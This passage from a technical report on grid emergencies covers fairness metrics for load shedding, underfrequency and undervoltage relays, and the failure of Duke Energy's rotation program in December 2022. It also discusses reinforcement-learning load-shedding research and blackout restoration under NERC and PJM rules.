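| 0.5 | 4.3 | 0 | 142% |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 813 | 234% |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 1,715 | 402% |

At an ε of 0.9, the fair solution in the worst scenario cuts five times as much load as necessary. Some of that extra cut helps nobody. If a storm has isolated one town, cutting power to other towns makes the outages more equal but does not restore the first town's power. Philosophers call this "levelling down". It could also happen in the three-district example if the utility kept Center and East off for a twelfth hour just to match South.

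Sundar and colleagues also tried changing the objective instead of adding a constraint. They minimized the sum of the cuts, each raised to a power p, which penalizes large cuts more heavily. The results were less predictable than with the constraint. In more than half of the scenarios the total cut did not rise steadily with p, and at p = 10 one solution cut over 7,000 times the minimum, which is possible only if the minimum was close to zero. Giving two loads double weight mostly moved the cuts to other loads and did not make the outcome fairer. Combining the weights with the ε constraint worked better, since it spread the cuts while still favoring the two priority loads.

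A weakness of the formula is that it compares losses in megawatts, so at an ε of 1 a village that uses 5 megawatts must lose as many megawatts as a city district that uses 100.

*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) avoids this by comparing shares. If rᵢ is the fraction of demand cut at substation i, and r̄ is the average of those fractions, the program must keep

Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n(n − 1) × r̄) ≤ β

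The left side is a version of the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if every substation loses the same share and 1 if a single substation bears the entire cut. The program uses AC optimal power flow, which accounts for voltages and energy lost in the lines. *Fairly Extreme* used a simpler approximation that leaves both out.

Fang and colleagues used the same 14-substation network but doubled the demand to 518 megawatts and tripped the largest generator. The remaining plants could supply 440 megawatts. Without an effective fairness limit, nearly all of the cuts fell on three substations. One of them, where line losses and network limits made power costly to deliver, lost almost its entire load. Tightening the limit, β, from 1 to 0.05 spread the cuts across the network. It raised the total cost by 1.27 percent and added 1.03 megawatts to the load cut, which had been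 about 81 megawatts.

The penalty for fairness was about 1 percent in one paper and up to 402 percent in the other. The type of emergency probably explains most of the difference. Spreading the cuts carries a small penalty in a shortage of generation, but the penalty can be large when lines are damaged or overloaded. A utility could reasonably insist on fairness during a shortage like the one in Texas and relax it in a transmission emergency like the one in New Orleans in 2025.

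Both programs also cover only a single moment, so they leave out the hours a household has already lost. They allow load to be cut in any amount, although a breaker disconnects a whole circuit. The equal-hours schedule cuts 10, 20 and 25 percent of demand in the three districts, which gives a coefficient of 0.27. A β of 0.2 would rule out this schedule, even though everyone in the rotation loses power for six hours each.

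*Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) extends fairness to repairs by dividing a territory fairly among repair centers. Each center adjusts its boundaries by exchanging information with its neighbors, which avoids solving one large problem for the whole system. This method does not determine which customers to disconnect in a shortage, so a utility would still need a separate rule for that.

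### Who should choose the rule

There is a good case for letting software apply a published rule. Tracking the hours lost on hundreds of circuits over three days is tedious, and people do it badly, especially at night while answering calls. Software would apply the rule the same way to every circuit and leave a record. Researchers studying the Texas outages could not get detailed outage data, so they had to rely on satellite data and phones that had gone dead, and Oncor could only deny that it had favored anyone. People could check such a denial against a record of which circuits were off, for how long and under what rule. The utility could publish the rule and the hours lost in each neighborhood without revealing which circuits serve sensitive sites.

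No calculation can show which fairness measure is right. In the three-district example, South is off for anywhere from zero to 7.3 hours, depending on the measure. An engineer who sets β to 0.2, or counts an hour in East as two, is deciding who goes without power in the cold. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* describes a scheme that switches between an "optimal" mode and a "fair" one according to a preset value for the network company's economic benefit. The company has an interest in how that value is set. After the storm, Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity complained to E&E News of "a severe lack of regulation, oversight and accountability" in how utilities make these decisions. An algorithm with privately chosen settings would not fix that, and could make it worse by making the result look technically necessary.

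A state utility commission seems best placed to make the choice. It can hold hearings, and it already sets many of the rules on which customers count as critical. It would have to decide at least which measure to use, how far back to count lost hours, how much weight to give medical need, and when operators may set the rule aside. A utility could then put the rule in its emergency plan under EOP-011-4, and the reliability coordinator reviewing the plan would have little reason to object.

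## Automatic, software-run and learned load shedding

A utility would need software to apply any detailed rule for sharing outages, and utilities already automate much of the switching. Relays disconnect load without an order when frequency or voltage falls too low. Rotation programs switch circuits off and on in turn once an operator gives the order. Researchers are also using simulated emergencies to train software that would decide how much load to cut and where.

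### Relays that respond to frequency

An underfrequency relay in a substation measures the frequency of the power there. If the frequency stays below the relay's setting for a short time, the relay opens a breaker and the customers on that circuit lose power. The relay needs no message from a control room, so it works even when communications have failed.

Utilities give groups of relays different settings so that load comes off in stages. ERCOT's stages in 2021 were typical:

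| Frequency | Load shed at this stage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 58.9 Hz | 10% | 15% |
| 58.5 Hz | 10% | 25% |

Most other regions put roughly 25 to 30 percent of load on relays, in three to five stages.

Suppose a grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and demand about equal to its rated capacity, suddenly loses 5 percent of its generation. If nothing else responds, frequency falls by 0.375 hertz per second and reaches 59.3 hertz in just under two seconds. The relays and breakers take another 0.3 seconds to act, during which frequency drops to about 59.2 hertz. The first stage then sheds 5 percent of load, which brings demand back in line with generation.

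On a grid with an inertia constant of 1 second, perhaps because solar farms supply most of the power, the same loss makes frequency fall by 1.5 hertz per second. By the time the first breakers open, frequency has fallen to 58.85 hertz, below the second setting, so the second stage unnecessarily sheds another 10 percent. Frequency then rises at 3 hertz per second until generators or batteries respond. A rapid rise can trip power plants, as happened to one Texas coal unit in 2021.

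Nobody can correct the settings during those two seconds, so engineers have to study them beforehand. PRC-006, NERC's standard for these relays, requires planners to simulate the whole scheme at least every five years, for shortages of up to 25 percent of load. The relay settings also have to fit those of the power plants, because plants that disconnect themselves before the relays have shed enough load make the shortage worse.

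Manual load shedding can upset this design. In 2014 the utility NV Energy warned NERC that keeping manual and relay circuits separate would raise the share of the remaining load on relays. It wanted NERC to drop the separation rule from the standard and cover the subject in guidance. NERC kept the rule, and in 2021 utilities in Texas had the same problem on a much larger scale.

Frequency relays also do not help in many shortages. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, grid operators in the southeastern United States shed more than 5,400 megawatts in total, at different times, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). This was the largest controlled load shed in the history of the Eastern Interconnection, but the lowest one-minute average frequency was 59.936 hertz, far above any usual relay setting. The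 inquiry still recommended studying how close the interconnection had come to automatic load shedding, because the interconnection had so little generation in reserve.

### Relays that respond to voltage

Undervoltage relays respond to a local problem that does not show up in the system's frequency. After a fault on a hot day, air-conditioner motors can stall. Stalled motors draw several times their normal current, which pulls the local voltage down further and stalls more motors. Cutting load in that area breaks the cycle. A typical relay acts when voltage stays below about 85 to 92 percent of normal for a few seconds. The delay keeps it from cutting off customers during a brief dip that would have ended by itself.

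Many areas do not need such a scheme. NERC's *Load Shedding Plans*, a 2010 standard that EOP-011 later replaced, required one only where the transmission operator or its planners found it necessary. The designer had to consider at least one of the voltage level, how fast it was falling, and the flow of power. The operator also had to coordinate the relays with other automatic equipment such as shunt capacitors, which raise local voltage. If the relays cut a large load and the capacitors stay connected, voltage can swing from too low to too high.

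### What "operator-controlled" means

EOP-011-4 uses the term "operator-controlled manual Load shedding" for load shedding that is not automatic. The 2010 standard used nearly the same phrase, but the first draft of EOP-011 had only "manual Load shedding". NERC's drafting team added "operator-controlled" after industry comments, and in summer 2014 it asked companies whether they agreed with the change.

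Their answers, which NERC published with the team's replies, show little agreement on what the phrase added. Colorado Springs Utilities thought it redundant, since manual load shedding already requires someone to start it. Wisconsin Electric complained that "control" could mean switching through the control room's computers or sending crews to do it. American Electric Power wanted operators to be free to use manual or automatic measures as the situation required, and the team answered that the revised text still allowed this. The team kept the phrase without defining it. The phrase was probably meant to distinguish manual load shedding from shedding by the relays, because most of the comments on the same clause were about the overlap between the two.

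Idaho Power came closest to addressing software. It observed that an operator's control might consist only of "activating the load shedding application" in the energy management system, the computer system control rooms use to monitor and control the grid. The team thanked the company and did not object.

NERC's standards seem best read as allowing software to choose and switch off circuits once a person has ordered load shedding. Utilities have worked this way for years. Duke Energy's written procedure, for example, told its operators to use a load shedding program before cutting load at the transmission level.

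A program that monitored reserves and began cutting load by itself would not fit the phrase, because no operator would have made the decision. It is harder to say whether the phrase covers a program that calculates how many megawatts to cut and gives the operator thirty seconds to confirm. The operator formally controls the load shedding but has no time to check the figure. The phrase also implies that the operator can stop the program and take over, as Duke's operators had to do in 2022.

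### How a rotation program works

The operator enters the number of megawatts to cut. The program has a list of eligible circuits, which usually excludes those that serve critical customers, and it receives live data showing each circuit's load and whether its breaker is open or closed. MRO describes applications that also include steps for confirming each switching command.

The program goes down the list, opening breakers until it has cut as much load as ordered, and starts a timer for each circuit it disconnects. When a circuit's time is up, the program disconnects the next one in the queue before reconnecting that circuit and moving it to the back. Reconnecting first would briefly make the cut too small. The program also has to keep measuring the load, since a reconnected circuit may use more power than before.

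A hypothetical utility has 600 eligible circuits, each carrying 8 megawatts. To cut 400 megawatts, it must keep 50 of them off at any time. If each outage lasts 20 minutes, the program must swap one circuit for another every 24 seconds, which takes 300 switching commands an hour. Each household would lose power for 20 minutes every four hours. To cut 1,000 megawatts, the program would have to keep 125 circuits off and send 750 commands an hour. A few people with a list of breakers would struggle to carry out the smaller cut and could not keep up with the larger one.

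### The failure of Duke Energy's program

Duke Energy had used such a program in the Carolinas since 2017, according to the newspaper INDY Week. The program was supposed to restore each circuit after 15 to 30 minutes. On the morning of December 24, 2022, demand was far above Duke's forecast, several plants had failed, and sellers in neighboring regions had cut back the power Duke had bought. Its two Carolinas utilities, Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress, had to cut load.

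The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report* (2023) gives the sequence:

| Time (a.m.) | Duke Energy Carolinas | Duke Energy Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6:27 | Program cuts 400 MW | |
| 6:50 | | Program cuts 600 MW |
| 6:57 | | Program stops responding while reconnecting load; staff disable it |
| 7:00–7:01 | Program cuts 600 MW more | |
| 7:10 | | Request for 200 MW more, which staff cut by hand |
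| 7:43 | | Request for 50 MW more |
| 7:52 | | Staff cut about 111 MW at the transmission level |
| 7:54 | Request for 300 MW more; program fails; staff disable it | |

The program failed in two ways. At Duke Energy Progress it could not reconnect customers, which harmed them but not the grid. At Duke Energy Carolinas it failed when operators tried to cut more load. The company estimated that demand without any cuts would have peaked between 8 and 9 a.m., so the program stopped working just before operators were likely to need it most. Duke Energy Carolinas held its cut at 1,000 megawatts, which was enough that morning. If another large plant had tripped at 8 a.m., the utility's staff would have had to cut the additional load by hand.

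Staff then had to reconnect circuits one at a time. Duke Energy Carolinas ordered power restored at 10 a.m., but FERC and NERC found that it did not reconnect the last circuits until 3:45 p.m. Some customers were therefore without power for almost six hours after the company no longer needed to keep them off. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff reported that, across the two utilities, about 5 percent of customers were still without power at 4 p.m. and the last got it back at 7:34 the next morning.

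About 15 percent of Duke's customers lost power, according to Utility Dive. In South Carolina, 94,893 customers lost power for an average of just under three hours, and some for more than ten. Duke had told customers to expect outages of 30 to 60 minutes, an estimate that assumed the program was working.

Scott Batson, Duke's chief distribution officer, told regulators that the program "did not respond" to commands to reduce load, as quoted in WRAL's *Duke Energy apologizes to customers*. He also said Duke had tested it on December 12, less than two weeks earlier. According to the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff, those tests missed the fault because Duke had run them only in simulation, to avoid cutting off real customers, and never with as many megawatts as it needed that day. A software update had also caused problems between the program and other Duke systems it depended on.

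Duke has since installed a patch and tested it, again in simulation. A full live test would mean deliberately blacking out thousands of homes, but a simulation is convincing only if it includes the connected systems and the full volume of commands. The state's investigators recommended a chart of which programs depend on which, so that an update to one prompts tests of the others. Duke committed to 101 corrective actions, starting with the software, according to WSOC-TV.

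The failure also strengthens the case for drilling emergency plans, which EOP-011 does not require. On the morning of Christmas Eve, Duke needed staff who could reconnect hundreds of circuits by hand. If operators always use a program when they practice, the utility will not learn how long manual reconnection takes.

### How a program learns to shed load

Relays and rotation programs follow rules that engineers wrote. In reinforcement learning, engineers let a program try actions in a simulator and give it a score, and the program gradually adjusts itself to score higher. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and energy storage among the uses of reinforcement learning on power grids.

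For load shedding, the design has four parts:

- The state is what the program receives at each step, such as the frequency, the voltages at several substations, the load on each circuit and the circuits already off.
- The action is what it may do next. It might shed nothing, or 20 percent of the load, at each of ten substations, which gives 1,024 combinations.
- The reward is the score for each step. It usually falls with every megawatt cut and falls steeply if voltage or frequency leaves its safe range.
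- The safety constraint is a limit that the program should respect whatever the reward.

Training looks for the policy, meaning the rule that turns states into actions, with the highest expected total reward:

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, c measures a harm such as time at unsafe voltage, d is the most harm the engineers will accept, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

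Engineers can leave out the constraint and give blackouts a large penalty in the reward instead, but the program will then trade blackout risk against load cuts. Suppose it loses 1 point for each megawatt it cuts and 10,000 points if the grid collapses. It will treat one more percentage point of blackout risk as equivalent to cutting 100 megawatts, because each lowers its expected score by 100 points. The person who chose 10,000 may not have realized that the number sets this tradeoff. The constraint makes the limit explicit, but it applies to the average over many emergencies, so a single emergency can still exceed it. A stricter method tests each proposed action in a separate grid model and blocks any that would break a limit. This check can fail if the model is wrong, and Entergy's and MISO's models gave conflicting results for the same switching plan in 2025.

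A learned program adds least where the physics is simple. If engineers know a grid's inertia, they can use the speed at which frequency falls to calculate how much generation is missing, and a short formula can set how much load to shed. Learning is more promising for voltage emergencies, where the right amount depends on the location, how many motors have stalled and which lines are out.

### What researchers have tested

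Researchers have studied learned load shedding for several years. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and colleagues trained programs to brake generators and to shed load when voltage was low, using small standard test grids. Later researchers tried to make such programs adapt quickly to unfamiliar conditions, or used load shedding to stop cascading failures. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) cites this work and applies reinforcement learning to cascades.

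Two papers from 2026 cover grid control more generally, but a load shedding program would share the problems they expose. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) trained its programs on a model with nine buses (connection points) and three loads, using 60,000 simulated episodes. Every load changed at random 20 times per episode. The researchers chose the size of those changes themselves because they had no representative real data.

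They also modeled each load as a constant admittance, so its power falls with the square of the voltage. At 90 percent of normal voltage, such a load draws only 81 percent of its normal power, which eases the emergency, whereas stalled air conditioners worsen it. A load shedding program trained only on constant-admittance loads could learn to cut too little in the voltage collapses where it would be most useful.

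*Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) studies grid control when load readings are wrong. Its simulated grid has 36 substations, ten generators that a learned program can adjust, and twelve that behave like wind or solar plants. The program chooses among five output levels for each adjustable generator, which gives nearly ten million combinations. The researchers compared uncorrected load estimates, estimates corrected by a statistical filter, and the true loads. Even with a simple hand-written rule in charge, corrected estimates kept the grid running substantially longer than uncorrected ones, so utilities could benefit from better data before they adopt any learned program. Better data would have helped ERCOT's operators in 2021, when their reserve reading was too high at the worst moment.

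There appears to be no public record of a North American utility letting a learned program shed load on a live grid.

### Speed, predictability and testing

| | Fixed relays | Rotation programs | Learned tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A fraction of a second | Minutes, including the operator's order | Milliseconds to compute, plus time for data and switching |
| Predictability | Acts at a known setting, but the megawatts depend on the load at that moment | Follows written rules unless the software fails | Can give the same answer to the same inputs, but engineers cannot easily read its rule |
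| Testing | Engineers feed each relay a test signal | Simulation, since a full live test cuts off customers | Simulation of many emergencies, but never all of them |

Even with Duke's program, Duke Energy Carolinas took 13 minutes from its first instruction to the first cut, and Duke Energy Progress took 25. Calls and confirmations probably took some of that time, and a learned tool that needed the same confirmations would be no quicker. To match the relays' speed, the tool would have to act without anyone's confirmation, and its load shedding would then no longer be "operator-controlled".

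Relays are also the easiest of the three to trust because they depend on few other systems. A relay that measures frequency itself keeps working when a software update breaks the control room's systems. A learned tool would need data from many substations, so the kind of fault that stopped Duke's program could stop it too.

If a learned tool handles 60,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, engineers could be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 20,000, but only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. A utility could check that by running the tool on live data alongside its operators, with the tool's switching commands blocked. But this would yield few real cases. Duke, for example, had never ordered rotating outages in the Carolinas before Christmas Eve 2022.

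## Rebuilding a dead grid under a transmission operator's restoration plan

If load shedding fails or acts too slowly to stop a disturbance, part of the grid loses power. Operators then have to start the Blackstart Resources first and use each plant to start the next.

Restoration is slow because a few generators behave very differently from a whole interconnection. Reconnecting 15 megawatts of customers has no visible effect on a normal day, but it can black out the first island an operator builds.

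### Finding out what still works

Operators first have to learn which plants and lines survived. They usually have a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the grid from scattered measurements, but it does not work in a blackout, according to PJM's operator training slides, *System Restoration* (2020). The programs that check for overloads depend on it. Breaker positions can also mislead. An open breaker may mean that a line is damaged, or only that the line sagged under too much current and has since cooled. A closed breaker may connect to equipment that broke after the power failed. Operators therefore have to telephone plants and send people to substations.

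They then choose a strategy, and PJM teaches several:

- Building several islands at once protects against losing everything if one collapses, but each island is weak and the whole job takes longer.
- Building one core island is faster overall, but if it collapses the operators start again from nothing. Distant substations may also run out of battery power while they wait.
- Energizing a long backbone of transmission lines gets power to plants and substations quickly, but voltage is hard to control.
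- Bringing in power from a neighbor whose grid is still running avoids much of the difficulty, if there is such a neighbor.

### Energizing the path to the next plant

The Blackstart Resource is often a hydro unit or a small gas turbine. Once it is running, the operator connects it to a dead bus in a substation and then closes breakers one after another along the cranking path.

Before energizing a path, the operator has to prevent it from picking up customers by accident. The operator can open every breaker at the dead substations, which is simple and safe but takes longer and uses up the batteries and compressed air that operate the breakers. Opening only the necessary breakers saves that energy, but the operator must keep track of exactly where the live part of the grid ends.

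High voltage is the next problem. An energized line acts as a capacitor and produces reactive power, which maintains electric and magnetic fields but delivers no energy. Too much reactive power raises the voltage. Normally motors, transformers and heavily loaded lines absorb the surplus. On a cranking path with little load, most of the surplus flows back to the generator, which can absorb only a limited amount before becoming unstable.

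PJM (2026) gives typical amounts, in megavars (MVAr) per mile, in a May 2026 draft of its restoration manual:

| Voltage | Overhead line | Underground cable |
|---|---|---|
| 115/138 kV | 0.1 | 2–7 |
| 230 kV | 0.3 | 5–15 |
| 345 kV | 0.8 | 15–30 |
| 500 kV | 1.7 | Not listed |

A hundred miles of overhead line at 230 kilovolts produces about 30 MVAr of reactive power. Two to six miles of cable at the same voltage produce as much, so a path through a city can be harder to energize than a much longer one through the countryside.

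Voltage also rises along a line that is open at the far end, by about 2 percent over 100 miles and 9 percent over 200. PJM generally aims to keep voltage between 90 and 105 percent of normal during restoration. To limit the rise, its operators start with a low voltage at the sending end, keep capacitors switched off until about 40 percent of load is back, and connect reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. They can also connect some customers along the way.

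Operators usually have to wait before energizing the largest lines. If detailed studies are not available, PJM wants at least 30 megawatts of generating capacity and 20 megawatts of load for every mile of 500-kilovolt line. A 50-mile line would need 1,500 megawatts of capacity and 1,000 megawatts of load. PJM also wants 600 megawatts of generation nearby, so that a short circuit would draw enough current for the relays to detect it. PJM describes these guidelines as conservative and accepts that operators may sometimes have to proceed without meeting all of them.

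### Reconnecting customers in blocks

Generators need load to run steadily, but each block of customers pulls the frequency down. PJM teaches operators to restore no more than 5 percent of the connected generating capacity at a time, and to estimate the effect with a formula:

frequency drop = (load added ÷ capacity connected) × 3 Hz

Turbine governors are usually set to raise output from zero to full as frequency falls by 5 percent of 60 hertz, or 3 hertz. A block of load at the 5 percent limit therefore lowers frequency by 5 percent of 3 hertz, or 0.15 hertz.

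In the first seconds after a block of load is connected, before the governors have opened the valves, frequency falls below the level where it later settles. In an island with 100 megawatts of capacity and an inertia constant of 3 seconds, a 5-megawatt block starts frequency falling at 0.5 hertz per second. How much load an island can pick up at once depends on its plants. As a rule of thumb, a steam unit can suddenly pick up 5 percent of its rating before frequency drops below 57.5 hertz, where generators disconnect. A hydro unit can pick up 15 percent and a gas turbine 25 percent.

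An exercise in PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a student guide, describes an island with 1,500 megawatts of capacity at 59.9 hertz. The 5 percent rule allows a block of 75 megawatts, which would lower frequency to 59.75. But the 2020 slides also advise restoring large blocks only if frequency can stay at or above 59.9, so the operator should first raise frequency to 60.05.

In another exercise, frequency is 59.48 hertz and falling in an island with 900 megawatts of load. PJM's rule is to shed 6 to 10 percent of load for each hertz to be recovered. Returning to 60 hertz would therefore require shedding roughly 28 to 47 megawatts, cutting off customers who had only just got their power back. The formula for adding load predicts that 28 megawatts would change frequency by less than 0.1 hertz. The two rules probably differ so much because the formula assumes that governors still have room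 to respond, and at 59.48 hertz and falling they may have none.

Cold load pickup, the surge in demand after a long outage that hampered rotation in Texas, also makes the size of each block uncertain. The slides give these figures for the current a circuit draws:

| Time after reconnection | Current compared with normal |
|---|---|
| First moment | Up to 10 times |
| After 2 to 4 seconds | About 2 times |
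| Up to 30 minutes | 1.5 to 2 times |

A circuit that normally carries 5 megawatts may need 10 when power is restored, depending on the weather and how long the outage lasted. As demand falls over the next half hour, frequency and voltage tend to rise, and the operator also has to correct for that.

Circuits with underfrequency relays should stay off in the early stages, because each dip in frequency could trip them. PJM advises adding these circuits as the island grows, starting with those that have the lowest relay settings.

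### Plants and substations that cannot wait

Steam plants lose time as they cool. PJM's slides give these restart times:

| Type of plant | Time to return |
|---|---|
| Small gas turbine | About 10 minutes |
| Large gas turbine | Up to 1 hour |
| Steam unit with a drum boiler | 1 to 20 hours |
| Supercritical steam unit | 4 to 20 hours |
| Nuclear unit | At least 24 hours, probably 48 or more |

The wide ranges for steam units reflect their condition when the power failed. A unit that was running is still hot and can return sooner. But without auxiliary power, fuel oil can congeal, bearings can be damaged, and a hot turbine shaft can bend because the motor that keeps it turning has stopped. Even a short delay in delivering power can therefore set back the restart by much longer. PJM gives priority to hot units that can return within four hours.

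Substations can go without outside power for only a limited time. PJM requires enough battery power for at least eight hours, but some gas-insulated breakers stop working after one to six hours without heating, and possibly after 30 minutes in cold weather. If an operator restores power to a substation too late, it may have no working breaker to connect a sound line.

During a blackout, nuclear plants rely on emergency diesel generators to run the reactors' safety systems. To reduce that reliance, PJM aims to deliver grid power to the plants within four hours, even for units that were already shut down before the blackout. Nuclear units can't supply power early in a restoration because restarting one requires two independent power sources from outside the plant, along with adequate voltage and a steady frequency. PJM therefore expects to restore most customers without nuclear generation.

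### What Requirement R1 puts in writing

Requirement R1 of NERC's EOP-005-3 lists nine parts that a restoration plan must contain. The right-hand column shows what someone still has to decide if the plan contains only those parts.

| Part | What the plan must contain | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Strategies that fit the reliability coordinator's | Which strategy suits the actual damage |
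| 1.2 | How the operator will fulfill agreements on outside power for nuclear plants, including their priority | What to do if there is too little power for every urgent need |
| 1.3 | Procedures for reconnecting with other transmission operators | When the operator's own system is steady enough |
| 1.4 | Each Blackstart Resource's name, location, type and capacity in megawatts and megavars | Which one to start first |
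| 1.5 | Cranking paths and the initial switching | Later switching, and a way around a damaged line |
| 1.6 | Acceptable voltage and frequency limits | What to do when a necessary step might break a limit |
| 1.7 | Operating Processes for reconnecting restored areas | When the areas are ready |
| 1.8 | Operating Processes for restoring the loads that the system needs | The order and size of the blocks |
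| 1.9 | Operating Processes for handing operations back to the balancing authority | When conditions meet the coordinator's criteria |

Parts 1.4 to 1.6 are mostly facts and numbers that engineers can settle in advance. NERC leaves the numbers to them. PJM keeps frequency between 59.75 and 61 hertz during restoration, but another transmission operator could justify a different range.

Part 1.8 covers the most common choice, which loads to restore first. It gives four examples of loads the system may need: power for substations, units to be restarted or stabilized, load to steady generation and frequency, and load to control voltage. NERC does not rank them, so an operator who cannot serve all four at once has to decide the order.

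### An example with one hydro unit and one steam plant

A hypothetical region loses power at noon. By 1 p.m. the operator has a 100-megawatt hydro unit running, with no customers connected. A 300-megawatt steam unit is at the other end of a 100-mile, 230-kilovolt line. It was running until noon and needs 15 megawatts of auxiliary power to restart. Its staff say it can be back by 6 p.m. if that power arrives by 2 p.m., but not until the next morning if it arrives later.

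The line will produce about 30 MVAr and the hydro unit can absorb 33. The operator follows the 5 percent rule, so no block may exceed 5 megawatts. Circuits in a town near the dam normally carry 2.5 megawatts each and will draw about 5 after the outage. Each block takes ten minutes, including the wait for frequency to settle. Energizing the line and preparing the plant for its first 5-megawatt block takes 15 minutes.

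One operator would energize the line immediately and have power at the plant by 1:15, 45 minutes before the deadline. This is risky because the hydro unit has a margin of only 3 MVAr. The figure of 0.3 MVAr per mile is a typical value, and if this line produces just over 10 percent more, the unit cannot absorb it all.

Her colleague would first reconnect four of the town's circuits. They would draw 20 megawatts and, at a typical power factor of 0.95, absorb about 6.6 MVAr, which raises the margin to 9.6 MVAr. But this takes 40 minutes, so power would reach the plant at 1:55, and one stuck breaker on the way would delay the plant's return until the next morning. The extra margin also shrinks as the town's demand falls back to its normal 10 megawatts, when the circuits would absorb only about 3.3 MVAr.

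The first plan looks riskier, but it leaves time for another attempt. If the hydro unit trips at 1:05 and needs half an hour to restart, the operators can still reach the plant by 1:50, provided the trip has not damaged anything. But high voltage could destroy a transformer on the path, and then they could not reach the plant that afternoon. The choice depends on how far the operators trust the line's figure, whether the plant's staff have left a margin in their deadline, and whether crews are already at the substations. The operators could also compromise by connecting two circuits first.

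Part 1.8 supports both operators, since it includes both restarting units and controlling voltage.

Suppose the steam unit returns at 6 p.m. The island now has 400 megawatts of capacity, four times as much as before, so the rule allows load blocks of 20 megawatts. But the steam unit needs, say, 90 megawatts of load to run steadily, and if it trips at that level, the hydro unit can suddenly pick up only 15. PJM lets operators count load on underfrequency relays as up to half of this emergency reserve, which would raise it to 30 megawatts. The island still could not survive the loss of the steam unit. The operator needs a third plant, or a connection to another island, to make it much safer.

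### When the restoration plan has done its work

The plan applies until the choice of the next load is no longer what NERC calls "driven by the need to control frequency or voltage". Under the 5 percent rule, an island with 100 megawatts of capacity can take a block of 5 megawatts, and one with 10,000 can take 500, more than any ordinary neighborhood circuit draws. Somewhere between those two sizes, operators no longer need to choose loads to control frequency. NERC gives no number for that point, and no alarm marks it. Voltage can remain a constraint for longer, for example at the end of a lightly loaded line. When an island joins the Eastern Interconnection, frequency almost immediately stops limiting the choice of load, and PJM no longer requires operators to track the reserve for sudden losses.

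Until that point, operators choose customers partly for their usefulness to the grid. A supermarket's circuit may come back before a hospital's because it is the right size and close to the generator. In the example, a hospital circuit that needs 12 megawatts after the outage would be too large for the hydro unit alone under the 5 percent rule. When PJM calculates how much blackstart generation it needs, its "critical load" consists of auxiliary power for plants that can restart quickly, outside power for nuclear plants, and gas facilities such as electric compressors. PJM lists hospitals, water plants and police stations separately as priority customers.

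Many homes may still be without power when the operator reaches the end point. After that, EOP-005-3 has no rule about which customers get power back next, and the utility decides based on its own priorities and any state rules.

### The clause that let operators fall back on strategy

A restoration plan can fail at its first step. When South Australia lost power in September 2016, neither of the two units meant to restart the grid worked as designed, according to PJM's slides, although both had been tested within the year. One could not start because of the switching sequence, and the other developed an electrical fault after 15 seconds.

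Even a plan that works will rarely match a real blackout in every respect. Under PJM's guidelines, utilities plan for a total blackout with no help from neighbors. The guidelines also assume that steam units shut down without damage, communications work, and every breaker still operates.

NERC used to explicitly require transmission operators to implement their restoration plans after a blackout, under Requirement R7 of EOP-005-2. An operator that could not execute its plan as expected had to "utilize its restoration strategies to facilitate restoration." As evidence of compliance, NERC accepted logs or recordings showing that the operator had implemented either its plan or its strategies.

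Version 3 dropped that requirement and reused the number R7 for testing blackstart units. In its March 2017 petition to FERC, NERC explained that the old R7 was redundant because R1 now told operators to "develop and implement" a plan. A panel of five industry experts had recommended retiring it for the same reason. R1 does cover the old instruction to implement the plan, but it does not repeat the fallback. NERC argued that the flexibility survives in Part 1.1, which requires the plan to contain strategies. By NERC's account, operators could still deviate from a plan they cannot execute, "so long as that approach is outlined in their strategies." NERC added that it did not intend to reduce their ability to adapt.

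The argument has some weaknesses. Part 1.1 does not mention deviation, and its wording has barely changed since version 2, when NERC evidently thought a separate fallback clause was worth having. NERC has also narrowed the evidence it asks for, which must now show that the operator implemented its "restoration plan", with no mention of strategies. The petition explains the standard but is not part of it. FERC's *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018), the order approving version 3, does not discuss the fallback. Only three parties had commented on FERC's proposal, and none opposed it.

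There are also good reasons to think operators are safe from penalties. The strategies are part of the plan, so an operator who follows them is implementing it. The most severe violation is failing to implement the "applicable" parts of the plan, and a cranking path from a broken generator is hardly applicable. A regulator also seems unlikely to penalize a utility for restoring power by another route after a storm destroyed the planned one.

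The operator's discretion therefore seems fairly secure when the plan cannot work, particularly if the plan's strategies allow for that. It is less secure when the planned route still works but the operator sees a faster one. The old R7 did not clearly cover that case either, because it applied only when the operator could not carry out the plan as expected.

PJM has gone further in its own manual. Its operators "shall use professional judgment" to modify the plan when actual conditions do not match the ones PJM studied. Since conditions never match exactly, operators have wide latitude. Utilities that own lines in PJM's area must coordinate any deviation from their published plans with PJM, but one that is cut off from its neighbors may restore or shed load as it considers reasonable. PJM is the transmission operator for nearly all of its area, so these provisions probably satisfy the condition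 in NERC's petition. A utility whose plan has no similar provision could add one at its next annual review, so that its operators would not have to rely on a petition from 2017.

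## Joining islands under the reliability coordinator's direction

Each island that operators build after a blackout runs at its own frequency, because its generators aren't connected to those of other islands. Once two islands join, they have more spinning mass and can share reserves, so losing a plant disturbs them less. But closing the breaker between them at the wrong moment can damage equipment and black out both islands.

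### What must match across the breaker

Operators have to match frequency, voltage and phase angle on the two sides of the open breaker. The phase angle is how far one island's alternating voltage is ahead of the other's, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. If one island runs at 60.1 hertz and the other at 60, the faster one gains 36 degrees every second. The two voltages line up once every ten seconds, and five seconds later they are exactly opposed.

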